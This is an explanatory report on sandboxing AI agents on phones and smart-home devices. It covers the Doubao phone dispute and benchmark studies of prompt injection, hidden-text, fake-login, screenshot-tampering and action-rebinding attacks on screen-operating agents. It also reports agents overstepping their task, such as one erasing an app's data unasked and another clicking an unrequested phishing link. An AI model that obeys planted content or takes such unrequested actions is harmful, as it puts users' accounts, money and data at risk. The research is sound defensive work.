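# Sandboxing AI agents in mobile apps, smart-home devices and superapps

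## What a phone's sandbox checks and what an agent changes

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, app functions or a screen. On a phone, an agent can order a meal, reply to a message or pay a bill; on a smart-home hub, it can dim a lamp or open a lock. Sandboxing, a much older idea, means that the operating system confines each program and blocks access to anything outside its boundaries until the user or the system grants it. Android and iOS sandbox the apps that a user installs, including apps that contain an agent. The sandbox keeps an app away from other apps' data, but it does little to stop an app from using its own legitimate access to buy the wrong thing, write to the wrong person or unlock the wrong door.

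### How Android and iOS keep apps apart

Android runs on the Linux kernel, the core program that controls access to files, memory and hardware. Linux can keep people who share a computer out of each other's files, and Android uses the same mechanism to separate apps. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, each app receives its own user ID and runs in its own process, so a recipe app cannot open a bank app's files. A filter has also limited which kernel functions an app can call since Android 8.0, and since Android 9 each ordinary app written for that version or later has run under its own security policy. An attacker generally has to compromise the kernel's security to escape a properly configured sandbox.

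iOS arrives at much the same result by other means. In Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each third-party app has its own home directory at a randomly chosen location, and it reaches information elsewhere only through services that the system provides. Access to user information and to features such as iCloud depends on entitlements, digitally signed entries in the app that nobody can alter afterwards. IAIK's *iOS Application Security* (2024), a set of university lecture slides, places the enforcement in the kernel, where hooks in the system calls consult policy modules before an operation goes ahead. On both platforms this isolation, which gives each app its own identity, process and storage and blocks everything else by default, is the operating-system sandbox.

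An app that could reach nothing outside its own folder would be of little use, so both systems let it ask for more. A permission is a grant, by the user or the system, that lets an app use a protected resource or interface. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* describes several kinds:

- Normal permissions carry little risk, and the system grants them when the user installs the app.
- Runtime permissions, also called dangerous permissions, cover such things as location, contacts, camera and microphone, and the app has to request them through a dialog.
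- Signature permissions go only to apps that carry the same certificate as the app or operating system that defines the permission. An outside developer therefore cannot obtain the ones that a phone maker reserves for itself.
- Special permissions protect powerful operations such as drawing over other apps, and many of them appear as switches in the system settings.

Android did not have these dialogs until version 6.0, in 2015. Before that, a user who wanted an app had to accept its whole list of permissions at installation. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) surveys research up to 2022 and describes the change as a move from all-or-nothing access to a choice over each dangerous resource.

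Apps also exchange data through the system. An Android Intent is a message between app components, such as a request to open a certain screen in another app. (It is unrelated to the user's intent, which is what the user meant by a request.) *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) uses the share dialog as an example. The developer of the first app offers a photo for sharing, the user picks a target app, the target app accepts the photo, and the platform makes sure that the target receives only that photo. This exchange follows the principle of multi-party consent, which allows an action only if the user, developer and platform all agree.

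### What the checks leave out

Each of these mechanisms uses an app's identity and a record of grants to determine whether the app may use a given resource. The user's request is not an input, so none of these checks can establish whether an action serves that request.

For most of the smartphone's history the omission mattered little, because someone who pressed "Order" had normally looked at the basket. When an agent places the order, the user no longer makes that check. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal written largely by Tencent engineers, describes a mismatch between the "task intent" that users authorize and the "resource primitives" that operating systems expose, such as files, processes and network connections. In its example, a user asks an agent to organize a project's experimental results and write a summary. The agent's process then holds general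 powers to read files, use the network and start other programs, and someone who gains control of it can combine those powers to do something quite different from what the user asked.

Mayrhofer and colleagues, all at Google, explain why Android limited apps so strictly from the start. On a traditional desktop, a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so ransomware can encrypt every file that person can open without breaking any rules. Android apps, by contrast, are "not considered to be fully authorized agents for user actions". A phone assistant that works across apps is an attempt to build such an agent. But the threats Mayrhofer and colleagues list include reading the contents of other apps' interfaces and injecting input into them. Screen automation, which operates an app by reading its display and simulating taps, swipes and typing, does both. It also weakens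 the share dialog, which works as consent because a person picks the target. An agent that taps the target produces the same signal without a person having made the choice.

### Ordering a small tea

For example, suppose an Android user says "order a small tea for pickup" to an agent inside a tea chain's own app, and the chain's server already holds the user's payment card.

| Step | What Android checks | What can go wrong and still pass |
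|---|---|---|
| The user speaks the request | Runtime permission for the microphone | The app transcribes a word wrongly |
| The agent looks for a nearby shop | Runtime permission for location | It selects another branch, across town |
| The app downloads the menu | Normal permission for the internet; no dialog | A product description contains text written to steer the agent |
| The agent fills the basket | Nothing: the app is changing its own data | The quantity is 40 |
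| The agent sets pickup or delivery | Nothing, for the same reason | Pickup becomes delivery to a stranger's address |
| The app sends the order and charges the card | Normal permission for the internet; no dialog | The server receives a valid order for the wrong goods |

The two dialogs in this sequence are for the microphone and location, and a user who has already allowed both for the app sees neither. The step that spends money depends on the internet permission, which Android grants at installation. CommonsWare's developer guide *Requesting Permissions* calls this permission the biggest exception to the rule that normal permissions have limited effect on users; Android does not ask the user for it because almost every app needs the network.

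The right order and the three wrong ones look nearly identical to the operating system. In each case, the same app, with the same user ID and permissions, opens a connection to the same server. The shop, the number of cups and the address are a few bytes inside a message that the app normally encrypts before it leaves the phone. Stricter permissions would not help the operating system tell the orders apart. Removing location access would eliminate one way for the agent to pick the wrong branch, but the user would then have to name the shop. The app cannot sell tea at all without internet access.

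The shop's server could refuse an order for 40 teas, but that would also block an office manager who wants 40 teas for a meeting. Whether 40 is an error depends on what the person asked for, which is found only in the conversation with the agent.

An agent outside the tea app might open it with an Android Intent and then press the on-screen "plus" button 39 times. The system checks whether the agent may operate other apps' screens, a permission the user typically granted once in the settings, but it doesn't check whether each press matches the user's request. The tea app's sandbox stays intact because the agent doesn't read the app's files or enter its process.

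### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named part of this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company stored its billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

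Nobody broke an access rule, and Hardy insists that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the company added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it, and could not specify which one a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

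Hardy considered obvious fixes, such as having the compiler reject certain file names, but this would need a new rule for every new sensitive file, and users sometimes have a good reason to write in that directory. His solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorizes access to it. The customer would have had to supply a token for the billing file, which he did not have. Part of this idea is used in phones. Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend "pickers" over broad grants. When an app needs a contact, the user chooses one from a list, and the app gets access only to that entry.

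An agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense, but it is more vulnerable than the compiler, which received the file name separately from its own instructions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single language model reads everything together, from the developer's instructions and the user's words to files and the results of tools, and has no reliable way to tell which is which. The paper studied coding agents on developers' machines, but a phone agent built around one model takes in a menu, a review and its owner's words in the same way. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source personal agents and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted data into a shared context.

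Indirect prompt injection exploits that mixture. An attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. In the tea order, an attacker might write in a customer review that pickup has closed and that assistants must use a certain delivery address. The attacker needs no access to the phone because the agent already has it, along with access to the account and the stored card.

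A user may ask an agent to follow the steps on a web page, so text that looks like an instruction is not always an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows instructions from a source without authority to give them and the resulting action does not fit the user's task. A filter that checks only wording cannot test either condition, so it will block some legitimate content and let some attacks through.

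Sources differ on how far anyone can prevent prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs a visitor's text as a command, which programmers can prevent by sending commands and data separately. A language model offers no such separation, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the view that prompt injection may therefore never be totally mitigated. Pirch and colleagues are more hopeful about the system around the model. They hold that some agent capabilities remain insecure by design, but that known operating-system techniques can reduce many of the vulnerabilities. The two positions are compatible, because the system can limit what a model has authority to do even if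 the model can still be confused.

### Attack, misreading or error

An attacker might cause an order for 40 teas, but so might two more ordinary failures. The agent can misinterpret an ambiguous request, or it can carry out a clear one incorrectly by typing an extra zero or pressing the wrong button. In all three cases, the operating system registers a permitted app taking permitted actions.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), in passages excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison, treats injection and misreading as separate risks. In its example of misreading, a user asks the agent to email "Mike" about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him sensitive information. The address book is genuine, the user did ask for an email, and no hostile text is involved. Such cases may well be more common than injection. Fortune's *Google DeepMind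 unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) quotes a company blog post about monitoring its own agents, which says that the "majority of flagged events do not stem from adversarial intent".

These failures need different remedies. Tracking where an instruction came from can expose the planted review, but it doesn't help when the agent picks the wrong Mike, since every word came from the user. Asking the user "Mike Chen or Mike Okafor?" resolves that ambiguity. A question helps less with a typing error, because the agent could ask about one tea and then enter 40. That case calls for a check on the final order.

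### Where an agent can sit

What an operating system can check also depends on where the agent runs. Six positions cover the cases of practical interest:

- An agent inside one app shares that app's sandbox and permissions, and can normally act only on what the app itself controls.
- An agent that runs as an accessibility service uses an Android component, built for users with disabilities, that can read other apps' screens and act on them.
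- An agent on a connected computer drives the phone through Android's debugging interface, a channel that, as *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) argues, agent developers misuse for want of a dedicated one.
- A privileged system assistant comes from the phone's maker or a partner and can hold signature permissions such as INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send taps to any app.
- An agent in a superapp works inside an app that hosts many third-party services, called mini-apps, and supplies their login, payments and permissions, so that the phone's operating system sees one app where the user sees hundreds.
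- An agent on a home hub sends commands to lamps, heating and locks, and the hub's own access rules take the place of the phone's sandbox.

An assistant may also bypass the other app's screen by calling declared functions, which are actions that the app's developer describes and exposes with typed parameters.

### The mediation layer

If the operating system cannot compare an agent's action with the user's request, some other component has to. A mediation layer can do this. It is code outside the model that every agent action must pass through, and it allows each action, refuses it or asks the user.

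Writing the rules into the agent's prompt is a common shortcut, but it doesn't put the checks outside the model. Li and colleagues apply Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, the component of an operating system that checks each access: it must be impossible to bypass, protected against tampering, and open to verification. Rules in a prompt meet none of these criteria, because they are only more input to the model they are meant to constrain. The checks must also cover every action. In Li and colleagues' experiments on three coding agents, the checks sat in individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the command line. The same mistake is easy to make with a phone agent. A five-cup limit in an ordering function achieves little if the agent can also order by tapping in the tea app.

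To decide well, the layer needs four pieces of information. The first is who made the request: the phone's owner, a guest talking to the kitchen speaker, or the writer of a review. The second is what they asked for, preferably from a record made before the agent read any outside content. The third is exactly what the action would do, including the shop, quantity, price and address. The fourth is where the data behind the action came from, since an address from the user's profile deserves more trust than one from a product page.

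Siu and colleagues give a formal version of this requirement. They call an action secure only in relation to an execution context at step *t*:

$$C_t = (p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t,\ E_t,\ S_{auth,t},\ G)$$

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr* the sequence of actions and observations so far, *M* the agent's memory, *E* the state of the outside world, *S* the set of sources with verified identity, and *G* a graph of which source may access which resource. Siu and colleagues note that *G* corresponds to ordinary access control. A phone's permission system therefore holds much of *G*, but it never receives *p*, the words "a small tea for pickup".

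They derive four properties from this context. The agent must pursue a goal that the user authorized, each action must serve that goal, instructions must come from authenticated sources, and information must flow only where permissions allow. *Not an A11y* (2026), which tests agents that run through Android's accessibility service, sets similar goals for phones. One is that the agent treat everything it reads on another app's screen as untrusted data unless the user has explicitly made it a source of instructions.

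These checks are hard to build. Siu and colleagues describe the functions needed to verify their properties as theoretical requirements, because verification means inferring the cause of a model's action from the workings of a neural network. Zhao and colleagues propose moving the checks into the operating system. Their agent would submit a manifest, a structured declaration of the task's inputs, outputs and permitted effects, and receive interfaces only for what it declares. This architecture is still only a proposal. It also assumes that the manifest is correct, and leaves open who would turn a spoken request into a manifest.

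How easily the layer can check an action depends largely on the form in which the action arrives. When an agent orders tea through a declared function, the layer receives the product, quantity and shop as separate values, and a few lines of code can compare a quantity of 40 with a quantity of one. When the agent uses screen automation, the layer receives a tap at a point on the display and must work out from the surrounding labels or pixels what the tap would buy.

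## The Doubao phone: an assistant that could operate every app

The Doubao Phone Assistant, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance, worked mainly through such taps. It ran on the Nubia M153, a ZTE handset sold in China. According to Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, the phone launched on 1 December 2025 at 3,499 yuan (about 495 dollars), for developers and industry professionals only. On a spoken command, the assistant could move between apps to make bookings, place orders, track parcels on several platforms and reply to messages.

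A user could ask the assistant for a milk tea. It would then try to open a delivery app, search for the drink, choose a shop and fill in the order, leaving the user to confirm the payment. The delivery company did not have to write any code for this or agree to it.

### The first five days

The trouble began on 2 December, according to the Chinese finance blog post *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀* (符, 2026). Some people who had let the assistant operate WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, were logged out with a message about an abnormal login environment. ByteDance withdrew the WeChat function the next day.

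DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026) describes human-verification tests, crashes and forced logouts in Taobao and other Alibaba apps. Alibaba's payment app, Alipay, also blocked the phone. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank showed users warnings to turn the assistant off before continuing.

On 5 December ByteDance restricted three more kinds of use, and 站长之家's *豆包手机助手调整AI操作手机能力* summarizes its reasons. The assistant would no longer collect the points and rewards that apps offer users, because these are meant for real people. It would stop operating banking and online payment apps as a precaution, although sensitive steps already needed the user's authorization. It would also no longer play some ranked games, to be fair to other players.

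### What INJECT_EVENTS allows

When a user touches the screen, Android creates an input event and delivers it to the app being displayed. The INJECT_EVENTS permission lets a program create such events itself and have Android deliver them to other apps. Bayton, a reference site for Android administrators, lists it as a signature-level permission for apps signed with the platform's key, so ZTE had to treat the assistant as part of its own system software.

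Android reserves this permission for system components because a tap counts as the user's decision, whether on a permission dialog or a payment button. A program that can press any button can, in principle, also press "Allow".

*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a security study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists permissions for reading the screen that are separate from INJECT_EVENTS, which press accounts often credit with this too. The component that operated apps held READ_FRAME_BUFFER, which gives access to the image on the display. It also held permissions for capturing protected video output and rearranging running apps. It could open an app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in memory, and work there while the owner did something else on the real one.

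Zou and colleagues call this combination "God Mode" and say that it bypasses the app sandbox. More precisely, it makes the sandbox less relevant, since the assistant can read whatever WeChat displays and press whatever the user could press.

The receiving app cannot reliably distinguish an agent's tap from a person's. Injected taps arrive through the same system channel as finger taps, and Android attaches no trustworthy label to show that an agent made them. Zou and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of any standard agent identity, which leaves a legitimate assistant with no cryptographic way to prove to an app what it is.

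### Fraud controls that expect a person

A bank's app treats a valid login, a familiar phone and taps on the screen as evidence that the customer is making a transfer. An agent can produce all three while the customer is looking elsewhere. The bank then cannot tell whether the customer tapped, an agent tapped at the customer's request, or an agent tapped on an attacker's instructions. In *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, an analysis for the law and security site Lawfare, Sacks (2026) reports that banks found it impossible to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

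One-time codes have a similar weakness. The bank sends a code to the phone, assuming that the phone's owner will read it and type it in. An assistant that can read messages and type into apps can complete that check without the owner.

The other functions ByteDance withdrew also depend on a person being present. Apps that pay people to watch advertisements are paying for human attention, and ranked games compare the skill of human players.

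An app can detect an unusual environment. Many apps look for signs of tampering with the phone or of malware that abuses accessibility services, and Zou and colleagues say that these defences treat automation by a legitimate agent as a likely threat. The app's developer can either relax the defences and let real malware through or keep them and shut the agent out. WeChat's error message referred to the login environment, which fits this explanation.

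In September 2026, some owners of the second Doubao phone got similar warnings and forced logouts when they signed in to Tencent's game *Honor of Kings*. Under ByteDance's rules at the time, the assistant was not supposed to operate any Tencent app, so the game was probably reacting to something about the phone and not to automated play.

### What the Tsinghua team made the assistant do

Zou and colleagues tested the assistant as a black box, giving it tasks and watching its behaviour without access to its code.

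The team first put imitations of WeChat and Gmail on a phone and asked the assistant to open the real services, but it launched the fakes. The assistant identified apps by features such as icons, labels and package names, and did not check the developer's signature. Android checks that signature when an app is updated, so a counterfeit could not replace the real WeChat that way, but Android does not stop a differently named app from using the same icon.

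In the phishing test, the assistant was asked to check a recent email. The email contained a link labelled "Open in Sheets", which the assistant clicked without examining the address, although no one had asked it to visit the site. A person might have hesitated when the page failed to load inside the email app, but the assistant opened a browser, went back to the email to copy the link, and pasted it into the browser. It then reported the result to the user.

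The misleading pop-up needed more preparation. The researchers installed a malicious app and gave it two powerful privileges: drawing over other apps and using the accessibility service. The app waited until the assistant opened Gmail on its virtual display, then covered that display with a "Network Lag Detected" notice and a refresh button. The assistant treated refreshing as a necessary step before summarizing the mail and clicked the button. The malicious app could redirect that click to a hidden action, such as confirming a subscription, while the assistant kept waiting for the page to load.

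An attacker who has already obtained both privileges can do a lot of damage even on a phone with no agent. But the virtual display makes the attack harder to detect, because the fake notice never appears on the screen the owner sees.

In another test, the user asked the assistant to forward a recently received message to a contact. The message contained a verification code, and the assistant copied it and sent it on. The assistant followed the instruction but did not warn the user about the code, which may have been a failure.

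The assistant also refused to transfer money or delete email, and it gave an alert about sensitive information. Android apps can use a setting called FLAG_SECURE to keep their windows out of screenshots. The assistant could not see pages protected this way, even though one of its permissions concerned protected video output. The setting is crude because it can't hide only part of a window.

These tests are demonstrations. Each shows one sequence of events, with no count of attempts, so they do not measure how often the assistant fails. Zou and colleagues do report success rates, but for a separate benchmark that compares Doubao with Aura, their own design.

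ByteDance answered a wave of similar demonstration videos in February 2026, without naming the Tsinghua study. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網傳豆包手機助手涉安全漏洞，豆包：惡意傳播並誇大風險*, the company said that the attacks worked only if the user asked the assistant to look at a malicious email or text message, that it had strengthened its protections, and that nobody had sent it a detailed vulnerability report. It called the videos a smear campaign. The complaint about disclosure may be fair, but the need for a user request is a weak defence, because people ask an assistant to read messages they have not yet read themselves and cannot know which one is malicious.

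### Security or rivalry

ByteDance mainly argued that the user had authorized the access. It acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS is a system-level permission, but said the assistant used it only with explicit consent. Li and colleagues at Yicai also report that ByteDance said the assistant would not carry out payments or identity checks for the user, and that the company did not store screen contents in the cloud or train models on them. China Daily (2025) reported that when ByteDance cut back the assistant's functions on 5 December, it also called for users' lawful right to use AI to be protected.

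The assurance that data is not stored leaves room for unease, because the data can still be sent off the phone. Sacks cites an industry expert who said that images of the screen go to the cloud for processing at each step of a task. A viral video, since removed, appeared to show a user's bank balance on other devices logged in to Doubao. Sacks also notes that when a phone's owner lets an assistant read a group chat, the other members have not consented.

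WeChat said that it had taken no deliberate action against the assistant and that its security controls may have been triggered. Many reports nevertheless describe a block. Outsiders cannot tell from the December events alone whether an existing control ejected an unfamiliar tool or WeChat introduced a new rule aimed at Doubao.

Defenders of the phone saw the dispute as commercial. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University whom Sacks quotes, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Ma (2025) explains in *What If ByteDance's Doubao AI Smartphone Belonged to Tencent?* that a person who asks an assistant to order dinner no longer opens a delivery app, browses its recommendations or sees its advertisements, so whoever runs the assistant gains influence over where the order goes. ByteDance has its own shopping and advertising businesses, which gives its rivals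 another reason to keep it out.

Both motives seem real, and their importance varies from app to app. Banks and telephone operators have since refused the assistant access, and advertising revenue can hardly be their main concern. Tencent has refused it access to dozens of apps, including a music player, where the risk to users' money is small. DeepSeek and Kimi, which also refused, offer their own AI assistants. As 符 notes, Tencent and Alibaba gave no reasons.

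### Must the app agree as well?

On the day the M153 launched, a Chinese industry body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines on agent security. Under the guidelines, an agent must not bypass another app's verification measures by simulating the user. The committee also looked ahead to "dual authorization", in which an agent needs permission from both the user and the target app, but acknowledged that a robust system would take time to build.

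One argument for this second consent is that although users can authorize someone to act in their own accounts, they cannot release a bank from its duty to detect fraud, or a messaging service from its duties to the other people in a conversation. The app's operator has to deal with the consequences of an error, so it should have a say in who operates the app. Android's own principle of multi-party consent also supports this. On the M153, the user and the phone maker had agreed, but the developers of the other apps had not.

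The legal commentary *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (冀, 2026) argues the opposite. If a user may press a button to search for flights, it would be odd for the same action to become unlawful when the user's agent does it. Asking thousands of apps for permission in advance is impractical and lets companies decide whether a competitor may enter the market. Those losing out would include older patients booking a hospital visit and disabled users faced with a complicated screen.

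冀 also disputes the rule's legal basis. Chinese courts developed dual authorization case by case under a general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, when no statute dealt with the question. A 2025 revision added Article 13(3), which forbids businesses to use improper means, such as fraud, coercion or circumventing technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. 冀 reads this as a choice to regulate conduct rather than require the platform's prior permission. An app's operator could still argue that Doubao's simulated taps circumvent technical protections when they get past the app's checks for human users.

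At least one court has leaned towards the apps. On 30 April 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard an unfair-competition case involving an AI agent and issued an interim order on the spot. In *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*, 杨 (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind and takes the order as judicial recognition of dual authorization. The order should not be read as a ruling on Doubao, because the account does not name the parties and an interim order is not a final judgment.

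*你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports that legal scholars at a Fudan University seminar reached a different balance. They broadly agreed that platforms should not demand a second authorization for everyday errands, but that payments and other sensitive transactions could justify an extra safeguard. Several speakers thought that platforms publicly cited security to justify a commercial decision. One lawyer, Chi Cheng, rejected both the view that any bypass is illegal and the view that anything the user wants is legitimate. He suggested letting agents handle bookings and searches, but handing the disposal of assets back to the user or asking for separate confirmation.

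### The second phone

ByteDance and ZTE tried again with a consumer phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, which went on sale on 16 September 2026 from 5,999 yuan. The ability to operate other apps was now a beta feature, according to Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*. A side key with a fingerprint reader confirms the owner's identity for payments and other sensitive actions. This restores some evidence that the owner is present, but a fingerprint does not show that the owner has read the order.

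The larger change was a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets a developer refuse automation of an app altogether or restrict parts of it. 萬's *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* lists what a developer can bar the assistant from doing: reading sensitive pages, simulating input, changing settings, and publishing or deleting content. These limits are finer than those FLAG_SECURE offers, and they apply at a layer above Android's permissions. They record what the developer allows but not what the user asked for.

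The dispute over SAEP is about whether a developer's silence counts as consent. For the first 30 days, the assistant was to operate other companies' apps only if those companies had agreed. After that, ByteDance would gradually let it operate any app whose developer had not refused, according to the app's level of risk. 杨 objects that this puts the burden of opting out on thousands of developers. Under an opt-in rule, however, small developers may never respond, and the assistant would then work only with large apps.

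When the 30 days ended on 14 October, 155 apps were on the list of those refusing the assistant (the first reports that day counted 151), including WeChat, Taobao, Alipay, Meituan and several banks. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) points out that the list binds only the assistant, so owners can still install and use these apps by hand. A week later, ByteDance chose to restrict the assistant's operation of banking, payment, credit and other financial apps. 联合早报's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* reported that the list had reached 166 apps by then and applied to both Doubao phones. It also noted that it was still unsettled whether the bank, the user or the technology company should pay for an agent's mistake.

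In November 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice on phones and other devices that come with an agent installed. According to 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规*, the notice requires app stores to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether they agree to agents calling their apps, and it bans forced calls without that agreement. This is close to the second consent that the December guidelines had proposed, and it appears to conflict with SAEP's treatment of silence. The notice's reach will depend on whether the ministry counts simulated taps as "calls", a word that more naturally describes the use of declared functions.

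The notice also says that agents on these devices should carry a unique identity code, based on national standards from June 2026. If the code reaches a bank's app, for example, the bank could recognize that an agent is acting and apply a lower spending limit or ask for another confirmation. The bank would still not know what the customer had asked the agent to do.

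## Experiments that hijack agents operating Android through the screen

The Tsinghua tests of the Doubao phone did not measure success rates. Researchers who have measured them have mostly used open-source agents, because anyone can run these repeatedly and read their code. In these experiments, the agent tries to carry out an ordinary request from the user. The attack comes from another app on the phone, or from text planted where the agent will read it, and leaves Android's sandbox intact.

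### Misleading text in ordinary apps

*Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentHazard, an early benchmark of this kind. The attacker has no app or permissions on the phone and can only publish content, such as a product description or a post. The researchers imitated this content by drawing replacement text over parts of the screen that outsiders can normally fill. They tested seven agents, mostly built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 58 tasks in eight apps on an emulated phone.

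The wording of the message made a large difference. A bare "Click here!" misled the agents in 9.8% of cases on average, a version that mentioned the user's task in 24.8%, and custom messages written by people in 28.8%. Human-written messages that tried to make the agent stop early misled them most often, in 43.1% of cases.

In one run, the user wanted a single recipe deleted, and a planted notice said the task was infeasible. The agent concluded that the app was broken, opened Android's settings and erased all the app's data without asking. Android lets anyone operating the settings erase an app's data.

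These agents were weak, completing only about a quarter of the tasks when nobody interfered. *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an enlarged benchmark with 122 live tasks, where the average misleading rate is higher, at 42.0%. Because the tasks changed too, the two averages don't show whether agents became easier to fool.

### What reaches the model but not the eye

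In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zidong Zhang and three co-authors attacked agents that run on a computer and control an Android phone through its debugging interface. At each step, the computer fetches a screenshot, a model that accepts images chooses the next action, and the computer sends a tap or text to the phone. The team tested five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Three used GPT-4o, and the other two used Qwen3-VL and AutoGLM-9B. The phones ran Android 14 and 15. The team assumed that the phone's owner had installed a malicious app.

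Older research on vision suggests that most people would not notice text at 2% opacity, though the team tested no human viewers. A model can read the text because it receives a number for every pixel, and tiny differences in those numbers are enough to form letters. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each read such text in at least 18 of 20 trials.

Screenshots also include areas the user can't see, because displays have rounded corners and a hole for the camera, but Android draws a full rectangle and copies all of it into the screenshot. On a Pixel 4, this leaves a hidden strip just under 80 pixels wide at one corner, enough for a short command. A third way to hide content is to vary its colour, because human eyes are less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness. The researchers made an image that looks plain white to a person, but in which the models recognized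 the WeChat icon.

The team tried seven attacks, 20 times each per framework where the attack applied, and every framework fell to at least six:

| Attack | Permission the malicious app needs | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text over the screen | Drawing over other apps | The model reads the text | 18 to 20 of 20 for each model |
| Text in the hidden corners | Drawing over other apps | The agent recognizes the command | All five frameworks |
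| Fake login page | Accessibility service | The agent tries to enter credentials | 20 of 20 on all five |
| Altered screenshot file | Shared storage | The model reads the added text or icon | 19 or 20 of 20 on four |
| Intercepted text input | None | The app captures the sensitive text | 20 of 20 on three |
| Recorded typing | Accessibility service | The app captures a payee's name | 20 of 20 on all five |
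| Command on the computer | Depends on how the text gets in | The computer's calculator opens | 20 of 20 on four |

Of the paper's attacks, only intercepting input requires no privileged permission, though the abstract stresses that a malicious app needs none. The faint-text attack counted as a success once the model had read the text, which was the harmless phrase "This is a line of text". This shows that an attacker can get words to the model unnoticed, but not that the agent will obey them.

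The fake login page test is stronger evidence about behaviour. The user asked the agent to log in to WeChat, and the malicious app covered WeChat with a copy of its login page. The agent tried to log in on the fake page in all 100 trials.

No Android rule prevented these attacks. An app with the overlay permission may draw over other apps, and one with storage access may change shared files. Some of the agents entered text by sending it as a broadcast, a message that any app can receive unless the sender restricts it.

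### What 20 successes in 20 trials supports

A perfect score in 20 trials does not mean that an attack always works. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is *p* multiplied by itself 20 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the lowest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.861$$

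The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 86%. An attack that fails one time in eight could still produce this score by luck.

The bound applies only to the test conditions, which were the same task, much the same wording and two phones. The risk to a user also depends on whether an attacker can get an app onto the phone and act while the agent is running. Zhang's team presents the trials as evidence that the attacks are feasible and makes no claim about how common successful attacks would be.

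### From the phone to the computer

The most serious demonstration began with a request for AppAgent to open WeChat and message Alice. To gain time, a malicious app with overlay and storage permissions displayed a faint instruction to wait three seconds for the network. AppAgent saves each screenshot in the phone's shared storage before the computer collects it. Across the frameworks, the delay between saving and collection is 50 to 500 milliseconds, long enough for an app to alter the file. The malicious app added an instruction to the screenshot to type a particular string.

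The model used the string as the text to enter. AppAgent's program then pasted it into a command line on the computer, which ran part of it as a separate command. The researchers chose a harmless command that wrote a file to the computer's disk, but a real attacker could have chosen a harmful one.

The malicious app never left its sandbox on the phone. The agent's program acted as a confused deputy, passing the attacker's text to another machine, where Android's rules don't apply, and executing the command there.

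Unlike prompt injection, this last step has a known remedy, which is for the program to pass the text as data so that the command line never interprets it. Open-AutoGLM, which encodes its text in a way that prevents the attack, was the only framework on which the calculator did not open.

### A tap that lands in another app

Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe an attack in which the model can judge the screen correctly and still do harm. An agent observes the screen at time $T_o$, waits for its model to decide, and acts at time $T_a$. The gap between the two is

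$$W = T_a - T_o$$

In their measurements the average gap ran from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task.

An attacker who controls a notes app can make an agent buy something when the user asked only for a new note. The agent captures the screen, finds the button for a new note and decides to tap it. Before it does, the notes app opens a shopping app whose "Purchase" button is in the same place, and the agent taps that instead. The attack, which the paper calls action rebinding, works if the switch comes after the screen capture at $T_o$ and before the tap at $T_a$. An incoming call can cause the same error without an attacker, when an agent that is about to send a message answers the phone instead.

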